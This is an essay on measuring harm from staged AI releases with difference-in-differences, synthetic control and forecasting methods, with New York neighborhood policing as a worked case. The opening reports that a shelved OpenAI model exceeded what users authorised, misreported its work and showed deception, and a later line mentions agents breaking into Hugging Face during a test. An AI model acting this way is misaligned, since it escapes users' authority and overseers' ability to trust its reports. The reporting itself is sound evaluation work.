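On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within what a user had authorised and on telling the user what work it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI also saw what it considered high levels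 of deception. None of these statements shows how far the model fell short of OpenAI's standard.

Two researchers raised this problem in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of Oxford called for a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

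If an analyst treats each model as a unit, the never-released group consists of cancelled and withheld models, which developers selected for their expected harm. Suppose a developer builds ten models and releases eight, which cause 2 harmful events per million conversations. The other two would have caused 20. The average in public records would be 2, but the average for all ten models would have been 5.6. This gap widens as the developer's tests get better at identifying dangerous models. A good safety record among released models is therefore weak evidence that the withheld ones were safe, or that the developer could have skipped the tests.

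Withheld models can't serve as a comparison group for released ones either. A withheld model causes no harm through public use because the public can't use it, just as nobody in a waiting region could suffer a fraud traced to the assistant. A model can also do harm before its release, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did during a test.

### How a release differs from a policy

Researchers developed most of the methods in this field to study public policies, such as the Medicaid expansions. The table compares those expansions with a police force that adopts body-worn cameras and with the 2026 AI releases.

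| | State expanding Medicaid | Police force adopting body cameras | Frontier AI release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the date | Legislators, the governor or voters | Police chief or city government | The developer, sometimes at a government's request or under its order |
| What they know about risk | Years of data on residents' health, plus other states' experience | The force's own records of complaints and use of force | Tests, partners' reports and internal use, mostly unpublished |
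| Do users then choose to take part? | Yes, eligible residents decide whether to enrol | Officers usually have to wear them, and the public has little say | Yes, customers decide whether to apply, switch it on and use it |
| Does the product stay the same? | Largely, since changes to the rules are slow and public | Largely, though rules on when to record can change | No, safeguards and prices can change within weeks |
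| Can access be withdrawn? | Yes, usually through a slow public process | Yes, by order | Within hours if the developer hosts the model, but not once people have downloaded the weights |

The biggest difference for an analyst is how much they can learn about what the decision-makers knew. A researcher studying Medicaid can look up the health data that a governor had in 2013. A researcher studying GPT-5.6 has only the company's summary of its own tests and one anonymous source's account of the government's thinking. If the release dates depended on unpublished test results, the researcher cannot adjust for them.

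Changes to the product cause a different problem, because two cohorts may receive different versions under the same name. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately intended, and planned to relax them over time. It also planned to give vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer defensive requests, according to The Next Web (2026). If harm were lower among the first general users than among later ones, the early users might be more careful, or they might have had a more restricted product.

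### Offered access and actual use

Releasing a product to a region or customer doesn't mean anyone there is using it. With a restricted model there can be four steps, each with its own date: an organisation applies, the developer approves it, an administrator switches the model on, and employees start using it. The developer controls only the approval, and the customer controls the other three steps. The Next Web reported that Astra stayed off for business customers until an administrator enabled it. The coding tool Cursor was already on sale when open-source projects adopted it, so the projects alone chose the timing.

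Suppose that one in five residents of the July cohort is using the assistant by September, and that it raises only its users' own risk of fraud. The release added 5 cases per 100,000 residents, so

effect per 100,000 users = 5 ÷ 0.20 = 25

Comparing users with neighbours who don't use the assistant can overstate its effect, because users chose to use it and may be people who do more of everything online. Suppose that without the assistant, users would have suffered 50 frauds per 100,000, against 32.5 among everyone else. The cohort's untreated rate is then still 36, as before (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 32.5). With the assistant, the users' rate is 75, which is 42.5 above their neighbours'. Only 25 of that gap is the effect of the assistant, and the other 17.5 would have existed without it.

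Dividing by the share of users works only if non-users are unaffected. That is doubtful for fraud, since a scammer can use the assistant to defraud people who have never used it. Some of the 5 extra cases would then be among non-users, and the figure of 25 would no longer describe anyone's risk. The effect of *offering* access, measured over all residents, still includes those victims. It is also closer to the developer's decision, because the developer can choose when to open a region but not who there will use the assistant.

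For these reasons the analyst should normally take the date of offered access as the adoption date and record use separately. The records of use then help explain how the effect changes over time. If only 5 percent of residents used the assistant in July, the same effect per user would have produced 1.25 extra cases per 100,000 that month. A rise to 5 by September would reflect more people using the assistant, with no change in the risk to each user.

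Medicaid researchers face the same gap, because many people who become eligible when a state expands the program do not enrol. But the state keeps enrolment records and publishes totals. Detailed records of AI use belong to the developer and its customers, so the analyst will usually need their cooperation to get them.

### What the record should contain

An analyst of any staged release needs six kinds of information. The preview of GPT-5.6 shows how much of this information outsiders can already find and how much the developer or government would have to supply.

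| Item | Public for GPT-5.6 | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rules | OpenAI described the customers as trusted partners and shared their names with the government | The criteria for proposing and clearing a customer |
| Waiting lists | None | Names of organisations that asked, with the date of each request, including those refused |
| Approval dates | Preview from 26 June, general release from 9 July | The date for each organisation |
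| Actual use | Access was through Codex and OpenAI's interface for software developers | Daily use by each customer, before and after general release |
| Safeguard changes | OpenAI expected to adjust the safeguards during the preview | A dated list of changes and the customers they affected |
| Reason for each date | The government's request, the model's capabilities and OpenAI's own uncertainty | The test results and messages behind the request and the clearance |

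The waiting list is easy to overlook, and a developer may delete it once everyone has access. It identifies organisations that wanted the product but did not yet have it. These organisations probably resemble the early customers more closely than those that never asked. Refused applicants should stay on the list, with the reasons for refusal. If the developer turned away applicants with poor security, dropping them would hide that the applicants without access are unusually vulnerable.

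For each reason, the analyst should note who gave it, when, and what they had seen by then. A planning memo written in May is better evidence than a July blog post explaining the release order, because the post's author already knows how the release went. The record should also include planned release dates that the developer missed. OpenAI had intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and a history that listed only completed releases would omit both that date and the test results that led OpenAI to cancel it.

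## Comparing early recipients with those still waiting

With one cohort and one comparison group, the analyst can do the subtraction by hand, as with the July regions. Adoption on several dates produces many such subtractions, and researchers long left it to a regression to combine them. The *two-way fixed-effects regression* is

Y_it = α_i + φ_t + βD_it + ε_it

D_it is 1 if region i has access in period t and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β is supposed to be the effect of access. The region levels α_i, shared shifts φ_t and remainders ε_it are the same as in the earlier model of parallel trends. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) reports that a fifth of the empirical articles in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2012 used a regression of this type, though fewer than a tenth of those involved staggered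 adoption.

β equals the difference-in-differences estimate when there are two groups and two periods. When regions adopt at different times, β is guaranteed to equal the average effect only if access has the same effect in every region and in every period after adoption. That is unlikely for an AI product, because its effect on a region can grow as more residents start using it.

### How positive effects produce a negative coefficient

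Suppose two regions would have no harm without the release. Region A gets access in period 2 and region B in period 3.

| Harm | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Region B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every number above zero is an effect of the release, and the three effects average 4. The regression coefficient is

β = 2 − 8/2 + 2/2 = −1

so an analyst would report that the release reduced harm.

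This coefficient is the average of two difference-in-differences estimates. Between periods 1 and 2, A gains access while B waits, which gives (2 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 2, the correct answer. Between periods 2 and 3, B gains access and the regression uses A as the comparison because A's access did not change, which gives (2 − 0) − (8 − 2) = −4. The release caused A's rise of 6, but the regression subtracts it as if B would have risen by 6 without access. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess call comparisons with already-treated units "forbidden" in *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021). If A's effect had stayed at 2, the second comparison would also have given 2, which is why the regression works when effects are constant.

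The same error shows up in the regression's weights. Each outcome gets a weight proportional to D_it minus the value predicted from the region and period averages. A has access in two-thirds of its periods, both regions have access in period 3, and half of all observations have access. The prediction for A in period 3 is therefore 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6. The actual value of D_it is 1, so the difference is −1/6, and more harm in A in that period lowers the coefficient.

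Negative weights fall mainly on early adopters in the later periods of the data, so the regression tends to understate harm that builds up over time and can overstate effects that fade. Borusyak and colleagues reanalysed a study of American tax rebates, where spending jumped and then quickly fell back, and estimated a spending response about half the size of the earlier estimate.

Regions that never get access reduce the problem. Borusyak and colleagues show that, when every region has data for every period, no weight is negative if there are at least as many observations on never-treated regions before anyone adopts as there are on later adopters still waiting after the first adoption. With monthly data for a year, the invented country has 4 × 6 = 24 observations of the first kind and 4 × 3 = 12 of the second, so none of its weights is negative.

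Passing the check does not guarantee that the coefficient equals the true average effect. Suppose the two-region example also includes a region C that never gets access. The counts are then 1 and 1, and the weights on the three effects become 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The coefficient is 2, half the true average, because the largest effect has zero weight.

### An effect for each cohort and period

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, start by estimating a separate effect for each cohort in each period, and average only afterwards. For the cohort that adopts at date g, the estimate for period t is

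ATT(g, t) = change in the cohort from g − 1 to t − change in the comparison group from g − 1 to t

The comparison group contains only regions that still lack access in period t.

To make the example more realistic, let the three regions start from different levels of harm. Without the release, harm in each would rise by 3 in period 2 and by 1 in period 3. The effects of the release are still 2, 8 and 2.

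| Harm | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (access from period 2) | 10 | 15 | 22 |
| Region B (access from period 3) | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| Region C (never) | 30 | 33 | 34 |

In period 2, A can be compared with both B and C, which each rose by 3. In period 3, A and B can be compared only with C.

ATT(2, 2) = (15 − 10) − 3 = 2

ATT(2, 3) = (22 − 10) − (34 − 30) = 8

ATT(3, 3) = (26 − 23) − (34 − 33) = 2

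All three are right. The old regression still gives 2 on these data because it removes the new levels and shared changes, and its weights stay the same.

### Predicting the missing untreated outcomes

Borusyak and colleagues reach the same answers by *imputation*, or filling in missing values. They first fit the region and period terms, α_i and φ_t, using only observations without access, which here are A in period 1, B in periods 1 and 2, and C throughout. The fit gives starting levels of 10, 20 and 30 for A, B and C, with untreated outcomes 3 above the starting level in period 2 and 4 above it in period 3. They then predict the missing untreated outcomes, which are 13 and 14 for A in periods 2 and 3, and 24 for B in period 3. They subtract these predictions from the actual figures, which again gives 2, 8 and 2, and average the gaps with weights that suit the question.

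The two methods give different estimates when the data are noisy, because Callaway and Sant'Anna measure change from the last period before adoption, while imputation uses all the earlier periods. Suppose a one-off wave of scams raises C's figure in period 2 from 33 to 35. Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimate for B becomes (26 − 23) − (34 − 35) = 4. Imputation gives 3, because it averages the unusual period with a normal one.

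Averaging over more past periods increases bias if trends were already diverging. If B's untreated harm grows by 1 more per period than C's, the cohort-by-period estimate for B is too high by 1 and the imputation estimate by 1.5. Roth and colleagues therefore favour imputation when the analyst trusts parallel trends over the whole period and outcomes are not strongly correlated from one period to the next. Otherwise they lean towards Callaway and Sant'Anna. I expect the second case to be common in staged AI releases, because fraud changes quickly and a rate from a year ago may be a poor baseline.

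Imputation can give much more precise estimates. In the tax-rebate data, confidence intervals from a method close to Callaway and Sant'Anna's were about 50 percent longer than those from imputation, and intervals from another version of that method were two to three and a half times as long as those from imputation.

### How often the choice changes the answer

Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-estimated 1,430 published results from 116 economics papers. Replacing the old regression with cohort-by-period averaging changed the sign of the estimate in 14.9 percent of comparisons, and imputation changed it in 12.0 percent. Many of these reversals were probably noise, since the two estimates had opposite signs and differed significantly in only 3.9 percent of comparisons for averaging and 2.8 percent for imputation. Standard errors were on average 40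 percent larger with averaging and 9 percent larger with imputation than with the old regression.

Business research may be a better guide to AI releases, because it studies events such as feature launches and a platform's entry into new markets. In *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, Proserpio (2026) found that the estimated effect changed sign in 25.1 percent of comparisons with averaging and 18.0 percent with imputation. Reversals under imputation were more likely in studies with no never-treated units. The figures come from about 30 papers, so a single paper can shift them noticeably. Neither Hull nor Proserpio knows the true effects, and some disagreements between estimators may arise because parallel trends failed.

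### Never-treated and not-yet-treated regions

Regions that adopt later add data to the comparison group until they adopt. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) uses the same layout of three regions and three periods and notes that the software package csdid, by default, compares adopters only with never-treated regions. With that default, an analyst cannot use B as a comparison for A in period 2.

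*Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) points out that the choice also changes what the analyst has to assume. Comparing adopters with never-treated regions requires that, without the release, both would have followed the same path. A developer may have withheld the product from the never-treated regions because they were unusual. Regions still waiting are often more like the early adopters, but they are also more likely to be preparing for the release. If both kinds of comparison region exist, it makes sense to estimate the effect with each and investigate any large gap between the estimates.

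If everyone eventually gets access, researchers cannot estimate some effects. Without region C, no region is still waiting in period 3, so researchers cannot separate A's effect of 8, or B's effect of 2, from a change common to both regions.

A popular extension of the old regression estimates a separate coefficient for each period since adoption. It gives 8 for A's second period with access, but only because A and B happen to have the same first-period effect. If B's first-period effect were 5, the regression would report 5 for A's second period too. Both newer methods leave that estimate blank, which is less misleading.

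### Which average to report

The three effects in the example have several reasonable averages, and each answers a different question.

| How the analyst averages | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every region and period with access counts equally | (2 + 8 + 2) ÷ 3 | 4 | How much extra harm was there per period of access? |
| Within each cohort, then across cohorts | (5 + 2) ÷ 2 | 3.5 | What has a typical region experienced so far? |
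| By time since adoption | 2, then 8 | 5 on average | How does harm develop after access begins? |
| By calendar period | 2, then 5 | 3.5 on average | How much extra harm did regions with access have at a given time? |

The first average gives A twice the weight of B because A has had access for longer. When early adopters may have chosen their dates because the effect on them would be larger, Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend averaging within each cohort first.

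Averaging effects by time since adoption can also mislead, because the mix of cohorts changes. Suppose an early cohort's effect falls from 10 to 8 between its first and second month, while a late cohort has only one month of data and an effect of 3. The average is 6.5 in the first month and 8 in the second, so harm seems to grow even though it fell in the only cohort with two months of data. Callaway and Sant'Anna's remedy is to average only the cohorts observed at every length of exposure being compared.

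CausalPy's tutorial *Staggered Difference-in-Differences* compares two averages taken over different periods. It demonstrates imputation on artificial data in which the effect climbs from 1 to 2.5 over four periods and then stays there. The estimates for those four periods are 1.07, 1.48, 1.94 and 2.49, all close to the truth. The tutorial then prints an average estimate of 2.31 beside a "true average effect" of 1.75. The gap arises because the 1.75 covers only the four periods of the climb, while the 2.31 covers all fifteen periods since adoption, for which the true average is 2.30.

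### Weighting regions to match the past

In the examples so far, each waiting region counts equally in the comparison, even if its harm never moved like the adopter's. *Synthetic control* instead chooses weights, usually positive and adding up to 1, so that the weighted average of the waiting regions matches the adopter's earlier outcomes. If one region gets access in July and two others wait, the method weights those two so that their average harm matches the first region's harm before July.

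| Fraud rate | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 19 | 25 | 22 | 31 |
| Waiting region P | 16 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| Waiting region Q | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| ¾ of P plus ¼ of Q | 19 | 25 | 22 | 25 |

The mixture matches the adopter in all three earlier months, so the estimated effect is 31 − 25 = 6. Difference-in-differences with equal weights and a June baseline gives 9 − 2 = 7, because half the weight in its comparison goes to a region where fraud never changes.

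A staggered release has many adopters, and the analyst can build a separate mixture for each, but small mismatches in the same direction then add up in the average. Matching only the adopters' average avoids this but can hide poor matches for individual regions, such as one mixture that is 5 too high and another that is 5 too low. *Partially pooled* synthetic control balances the two approaches with a parameter that runs from 0 (separate matches) to 1 (matching the average). *Small Samples and Short Panels* (2026) explains that, in theory, 1 is the better choice when all units adopt together. When adoption dates differ, the separate matches matter too, because opposite mismatches in July and October may not produce errors that cancel.

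The regions available for the mixture also change over time, because a region can no longer contribute once its own access begins (*Risk-Set Transported Synthetic Control with Difference-in-Differences Adjustment under Staggered Treatment Adoption*, 2026). A region that gains access in October can help estimate the July cohort's untreated fraud in September but not in November.

Synthetic control is most useful when a few adopters have long records and the parallel trends assumption looks doubtful. With three months of data before release and eight waiting regions, a close match may be luck. The other main approach, forecasting from a region's own past, also needs a long record but no comparison group.

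### Small cohorts and Bayesian estimates

Estimating a separate effect for every cohort and period leaves little data for each estimate. The July cohort in the invented country has four regions, and a pilot might have one. Bayesian methods combine the data with a *prior*, a statement of which effects are plausible, made before seeing the results. This gives steadier estimates when data are scarce.

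Chib and Shimizu (2026), in *Potential Outcome Modeling and Estimation in DiD Designs with Staggered Treatments*, jointly model outcomes with and without treatment. For small samples, they use a prior that pulls small effects towards zero but leaves large ones mostly unchanged. As a simpler example of this pull, a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 would halve an estimate of 5 extra cases with a standard error of 5, to 2.5.

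Pulling estimates toward a prior reduces false alarms from tiny cohorts, but it also makes a modest real harm look smaller. A developer that supplies the prior has an interest in a low estimate. The analyst should fix the prior before seeing the results and show how the estimate changes under a prior that assumes more harm.

*Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (Arora and Wagle, 2026) uses a prior that sorts cohort-by-period effects into groups and gives each group a single value. If the effects in the July cohort's second and third months look alike, the method can pool them without forcing the first month's effect to match. *Fused Extended Two-Way Fixed Effects for Difference-in-Differences With Staggered Adoptions* (Faletto, 2025) does something similar without a prior, by penalising differences between neighbouring effects. It mentions products released region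 by region as a possible use. Both approaches help if some effects are equal or nearly equal. If the effects differ and the data are too noisy to show it, pooling can bring back some of the old regression's bias.

### What better averaging cannot fix

All the difference-in-differences methods here, including the Bayesian ones, assume parallel trends. According to Callaway and Sant'Anna, this assumption allows regions to adopt early because they expect a large effect from the product, but not because of how they expect outcomes to develop without it. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille likewise rule out adoption in response to a bad shock, which excludes an organisation that applies for a security model because it has just been attacked.

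Suppose the developer never opened region C because it expected fraud there to surge, and it was right. C's harm in period 3 is 40 instead of 34, and nothing else in the earlier table changes. The cohort-by-period estimates become

ATT(2, 2) = (15 − 10) − 3 = 2

ATT(2, 3) = (22 − 10) − (40 − 30) = 2

ATT(3, 3) = (26 − 23) − (40 − 33) = −4

Imputation gives the same three numbers, which average 0, although the release added an average of 4. Synthetic control fails too, because C is the only region still waiting in period 3 and would get all the weight. C's outcomes moved in parallel with B's until the surge, so the earlier data don't reveal the problem, and the only clue is the developer's reason for holding C back.

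## Forecasting harm without the release from earlier data

An analyst who can't trust region C as a comparison can instead use each adopter's pre-release record to forecast what its outcomes would have been without the release. The estimated effect is the difference between the forecast and what happened, so the analyst can use this method even when everyone eventually adopts.

New York City's police department introduced "neighborhood policing" between 2015 and 2018. The policy added specialised community officers and gave patrol officers time away from emergency calls to meet residents and work on local problems. All 76 residential precincts eventually adopted it. *Heterogeneous causal effects of neighborhood policing in New York City* (Antonelli and Beck, 2020) estimated its effect from 156 months of data, from 2006 to 2018. Even the first precincts to adopt had more than nine years of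 data from before the policy.

### A level, a slope and noise

Antonelli and Beck use a *Bayesian structural time-series model*, which builds each precinct's untreated outcomes from a few simple parts:

Y_t = μ_t + ε_t

μ_t = μ_{t−1} + δ_{t−1} + η_t

δ_t = δ_{t−1} + ζ_t

Y_t lists the untreated outcomes of all 76 precincts in month t. For each precinct, μ is the underlying level, δ is the slope (the change in level expected over the next month), and ε is that month's noise. The random terms η and ζ let the level and slope drift. If they are small, the forecast follows a steady long-run trend, and if they are large, it depends mostly on the last few months.

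The noise can be correlated between precincts, since a hot weekend may raise crime in several at once. But 76 precincts form 2,850 pairs, too many to estimate a separate correlation for each from the 111 months of data before the first adoption. Antonelli and Beck therefore assume that the noise in two precincts with no common border is unrelated in a given month, once the model accounts for the noise in all the other precincts. They estimate the correlations first and then treat those estimates as exact, which leaves out some uncertainty.

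Getting from this model to an effect takes four steps:

1. The analyst chooses priors for the sizes of the noise and the drifts.
2. A computer combines the priors with the data from before adoption. The result, called the posterior, is a large collection of plausible levels, slopes and variances.
3. For each member of that collection, the computer simulates every precinct forward from its adoption date as if the policy had never arrived.
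4. The analyst subtracts each simulated outcome from the actual one and averages the differences across precincts at the same time since adoption.

Each simulation gives one average effect for each month since adoption, and the middle 95 percent of the values for a given month form a *credible interval*.

Antonelli and Beck use a second model as a check, in which data from precincts still waiting for the policy also correct the forecasts for their neighbours. Suppose a waiting precinct has 5 more arrests than forecast, and its noise has the same variance as an adopting neighbour's and a correlation of 0.6 with it. The neighbour's forecast then rises by 0.6 × 5 = 3. So this model makes some use of comparisons between precincts, although it can forecast without them.

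### What stationarity means

The forecast is right on average only if untreated outcomes keep evolving after adoption as they did before. Antonelli and Beck call this assumption *stationarity*. For precincts that adopt at date g, it requires that

P(Y_it(∞) | Y_{i,t−1}(∞), G_i = g) is the same for every t from month 2 to month g + q

The rule that relates untreated outcomes in one month to those in the next must stay the same, even if the outcomes change. For example, if arrests fell by an average of 1 a month before adoption, the rule can have them continue to fall at that rate without adoption. The rule can also use several past months, and must do so if the analyst wants to estimate a slope, because one month's figure isn't enough to calculate it.

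A forecast that assumes stationarity compares adopters with their own past rather than with other precincts, so it tolerates some unmeasured causes of both timing and outcome. Suppose unrecorded growth in a nightlife district adds 2 arrests a month in certain precincts, and the department adopts the policy there first. Difference-in-differences, which assumes parallel trends, would attribute the extra growth to the policy. A forecast from the precincts' own records already includes that growth, provided it continues at the same pace. The forecast also accounts for a hidden seasonal cause if the model can learn the cycle.

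Antonelli and Beck's mathematical demonstration is less convincing. In it, units adopt when a hidden variable is above average, and the algebra treats the variable's expected value as shrinking by the same proportion every period, before and after adoption. If it halved each period, its value ten periods before adoption would be about 1,000 times its value at adoption. But such a variable would tend to rise before adoption and fall back afterwards, so its pattern among adopters would change at adoption. A flexible forecast still had fairly little bias in their simulations, but the algebra does not explain why.

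A hidden cause breaks stationarity if its behaviour or its influence changes around the adoption date. If a precinct gets a new commander in the same month as the policy, and the commander would have cut arrests anyway, the forecast won't include that cut and the analyst will attribute it to the policy. Likewise, a developer might release an assistant in a region in July because banks there are launching instant payments that month. If instant payments increase fraud, the analyst will attribute the increase to the assistant.

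### Testing the forecasts on earlier months

Antonelli and Beck tested their method on data from months before any precinct had adopted. They gave each precinct an artificial adoption date between months 71 and 100, added an effect of known size from that date, and checked whether the method recovered that effect over ten months. Precincts with higher outcomes in the first 50 months tended to get earlier dates.

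For misdemeanor arrests, the estimates had almost no bias, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true effect about 95 percent of the time. Estimates for violent crime and for "proactive" arrests, which usually start with police activity rather than a victim's complaint, had a small bias. With the second model, the share of intervals containing the true effect fell to about 86 percent in the later months.

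This is good evidence that the forecasting rule was stable, because the test covers a turbulent period. *Effects of New York City's Neighborhood Policing Policy* (Beck, Antonelli and Piñeros, 2021), a companion study, reports that police stops of pedestrians fell from 680,000 in 2011 to fewer than 46,000 in 2015. The test can also catch bad forecasts. Beck and colleagues excluded calls to the city's non-emergency hotline from their study because the forecasts of those calls were inaccurate.

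But the artificial dates depended only on long-standing differences between precincts, which difference-in-differences can usually adjust for too. The test therefore provides little evidence about dates chosen because of a recent or expected change in crime.

### Fewer arrests, but no clear change in violent crime

In the month before adoption, the average precinct made 183 misdemeanor arrests, of which 55 were proactive. Antonelli and Beck estimate that the policy reduced misdemeanor arrests by 25 (14 percent) and proactive arrests by 11.5 (21 percent) in its first month. The effect on misdemeanor arrests then shrank, and its credible interval included zero from the fifth month on. The effect on proactive arrests was steadier, and its interval included zero only in the last three of the ten months. Proactive arrests fell most clearly in working-class areas with larger Black or Latino populations,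 and showed no fall in wealthier, mostly white parts of Manhattan.

The estimated effect on violent crime was close to zero throughout. Antonelli and Beck conclude that the policy does not reduce violent crime, but acknowledge that an effect might take longer than ten months to appear. The choice of outcome matters a lot here, because an analyst who used arrests as a measure of crime would have concluded that crime fell sharply.

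The drop in arrests is visible even without the model. Using data up to September 2019, Beck and colleagues found that proactive arrests fell from 55 in the month before adoption to 46 in the month of adoption, compared with their forecast of 58. Precincts adopted on many different dates over more than three years, so a single citywide event, such as a protest or a police slowdown, is unlikely to explain the drop. Difference-in-differences and synthetic control gave broadly similar results.

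### Who decided which precincts went first

The police department ran the rollout centrally, so it is more like a developer staging a release than like states deciding for themselves whether to expand Medicaid. Beck and colleagues report that city officials did not explain the order of the rollout and that their analyses found no evident pattern in it.

News reports from the time give some of the reasons. Officials said they chose four pilot precincts that had some issues but were not the city's most problematic (Mays, 2015, *Officers Will Take Breaks From 911 Calls in New Community Policing*), though News 12 described the pilot precincts as high-crime. In 2017 the department brought the policy to Staten Island's 123rd Precinct, the city's safest residential precinct for six years, before the 121st, which had the borough's second-highest crime rates. The department said the 123rd could reassign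 existing staff, while the 121st needed more officers (Rizzi, 2017, *Neighborhood Policing on Staten Island Leaves Out Most Dangerous Precinct*).

If precincts adopted in order of spare staff, the forecasts suffer little as long as staffing was unrelated to the trend in arrests. But if a precinct adopted when extra officers arrived, the estimate combines the effect of the policy with that of the officers. The city hired 1,300 additional officers during the programme and assigned many of them to neighborhood policing, so the results are best read as the combined effect of the policy and the added officers. The Staten Island case also differs from the validation test, in which precincts with high outcomes tended to adopt first.

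The dates are slightly uncertain. Antonelli and Beck write that the policy started in two precincts in May 2015, while NYPD's *Neighborhood Policing Now in Every Neighborhood in New York City* (2018) says the pilot began in four that month. The department announced when precincts finished introducing the policy but not when they started, so Beck and colleagues assumed each introduction took one month. Moving the dates two or three months earlier changed only the timing of the effects.

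There is little sign that officers changed their behaviour before the programme began. When a reporter visited the 79th Precinct for Gotham Gazette's *NYPD Expands Neighborhood Policing Program*, officers did not seem to know the details of the programme, which had just begun, and residents were surprised to hear of it. This evidence comes from only one precinct, but it fits the statistical results.

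### Why an accurate forecast can give a worse estimate

Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2024) argue in *Forecasted Treatment Effects* that, for estimating an average effect, it matters more that forecasts are unbiased than that they are accurate. The forecast for each unit can be badly wrong, as long as the errors average out to zero.

Suppose a release has no effect on any of 100 customers, and an analyst compares two forecasting methods. Method A's errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 incidents. Method B's forecasts are 3 incidents too low on average, and its errors vary independently around that average with a standard deviation of 2. Method B is much closer for a typical customer. But averaged over all 100 customers, method A gives an estimated effect near zero with a standard error of 1, while method B gives about 3 extra incidents per customer with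 a standard error of 0.2. With more customers, method B's standard error would shrink further, but its estimate would still be about 3 incidents too high.

Unbiased forecasts can be very simple. If untreated outcomes fluctuate around a fixed mean, or drift up and down without a preferred direction, any weighted average of past outcomes is unbiased when the weights are fixed in advance and add up to 1. The latest value alone will do. If outcomes follow a steady trend, the analyst must allow for it. With two past periods, the straight-line forecast for the next one is

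2 × latest value − the value before it

In simulations with 1,000 units whose outcomes rose by 1 each period, forecasting with the latest value gave a bias of 1, and averaging the last five values gave a bias of 3. A straight line through the last two values removed almost all the bias but raised the standard error from 0.04 to 0.07. A curve can follow more complicated trends but adds still more noise. The forecast with the smallest errors on earlier data may still be biased, because lower noise can offset some bias. Botosaru and colleagues recommend reporting results for several types of trend.

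This approach can work with short records. One study used only five earlier years of data to forecast suicide rates among women in 36 American states that introduced no-fault divorce. Like earlier studies that used comparison groups, it found a decrease that was not statistically significant.

The approach cannot handle an unforecastable shock that hits all adopters after the release. Such a shock pushes all the forecast errors in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. The analyst then needs a comparison group that experienced the shock but not the release, or another outcome that the shock affects but the release does not.

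### Using other units to improve a forecast

If a unit's own record is short or noisy, data from other units can help. Gevorgyan, Kalogeropoulos and Alexopoulos (2026), in *Exchangeable Gaussian Processes for Staggered-Adoption Policy Evaluation*, split each unit's underlying path into two curves:

f_i(t) = μ(t) + g_i(t)

Here μ(t) is a curve that all units share, and g_i(t) is unit i's departure from it. Each curve has a *Gaussian process* prior, which makes similar values at nearby times likely without fixing the curve's shape in advance. The model estimates the shared curve from all units' data. A unit's forecast stays close to that curve when its data are noisy, but can depart from it when they show a clear pattern of their own.

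They applied the model to weekly sales at Greek petrol stations, 864 of which the tax authority audited at different times in 2023. The model forecast each audited station's sales from that station's earlier weeks and the records of 20 randomly chosen stations that the authority never audited. In tests with fake audit dates, the typical error grew from 0.16 one week ahead to 0.40 nine weeks ahead, on the study's scale for sales. For most forecast horizons, about 95 percent of actual outcomes fell inside the 95 percent intervals, so the forecasts looked well calibrated.

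Yet the forecasts were slightly too low on average, as in method B. With fake dates, where the true effect was zero, the model estimated an average weekly effect of 0.022 (95 percent interval 0.012 to 0.033). The estimate for the real audits was 0.041 (0.034 to 0.048). Gevorgyan and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive. Subtracting one estimate from the other wouldn't settle the question, because the two cover different weeks and the bias may vary over time. The model also used counts of alerts from the stations' monitoring equipment, assuming that the audits did not affect them. That assumption is doubtful, because the audits were meant to improve the monitoring.

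Two methods with similar errors on earlier data can also disagree about the effect. For California's 1988 tobacco programme, the Gaussian-process model had a typical test error of 7.3 packs of cigarettes per person per year, compared with 6.9 for a hybrid of synthetic control and difference-in-differences. But the Gaussian-process model estimated the programme's effect at 19.6 fewer packs, while the hybrid estimated 14.4.

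Antonelli, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive models for panel data causal inference*, take another approach to state opioid policies, predicting each period's outcome from the untreated outcome in the period before. Where a state already had the policy in that earlier period, they estimate the untreated outcome by subtracting the policy's effect from the observed one. The four approaches make different assumptions about what determines the adoption date.

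| Approach | What the date may depend on | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Antonelli and Beck | Hidden causes that leave the forecasting rule unchanged | The rule stays the same after adoption |
| Botosaru and colleagues | Nothing related to untreated outcomes | No unforecastable shock hits all adopters |
| Gevorgyan and colleagues | The unit's own past outcomes and measured characteristics | The policy does not change those characteristics |
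| Antonelli and colleagues | The untreated outcome in the previous period | The effect is similar in every state |

None of them allows for a developer that sets dates using accurate private information about future harm.

### A forecast for the July cohort

Suppose that fraud in the July cohort had an underlying level of 30 cases per 100,000 residents in June and was rising by 1 case a month. The forecast without the assistant is then 31 for July, 32 for August and 33 for September. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 1 for the monthly noise, 1 for the drift in the level and 0.5 for the drift in the slope. With a long earlier record, the variance of the forecast h months ahead is

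V(h) = 1.75 + 1.5h + 0.75h² + (h − 1)h(2h − 1)/24

The h² term reflects uncertainty about the slope in June, because an error in the slope adds to the forecast error every month. The last term allows for later changes in the slope. The 95 percent interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of V(h).

| Month | Forecast without release | 95% interval | Actual | Estimated effect |
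|---|---|---|---|---|
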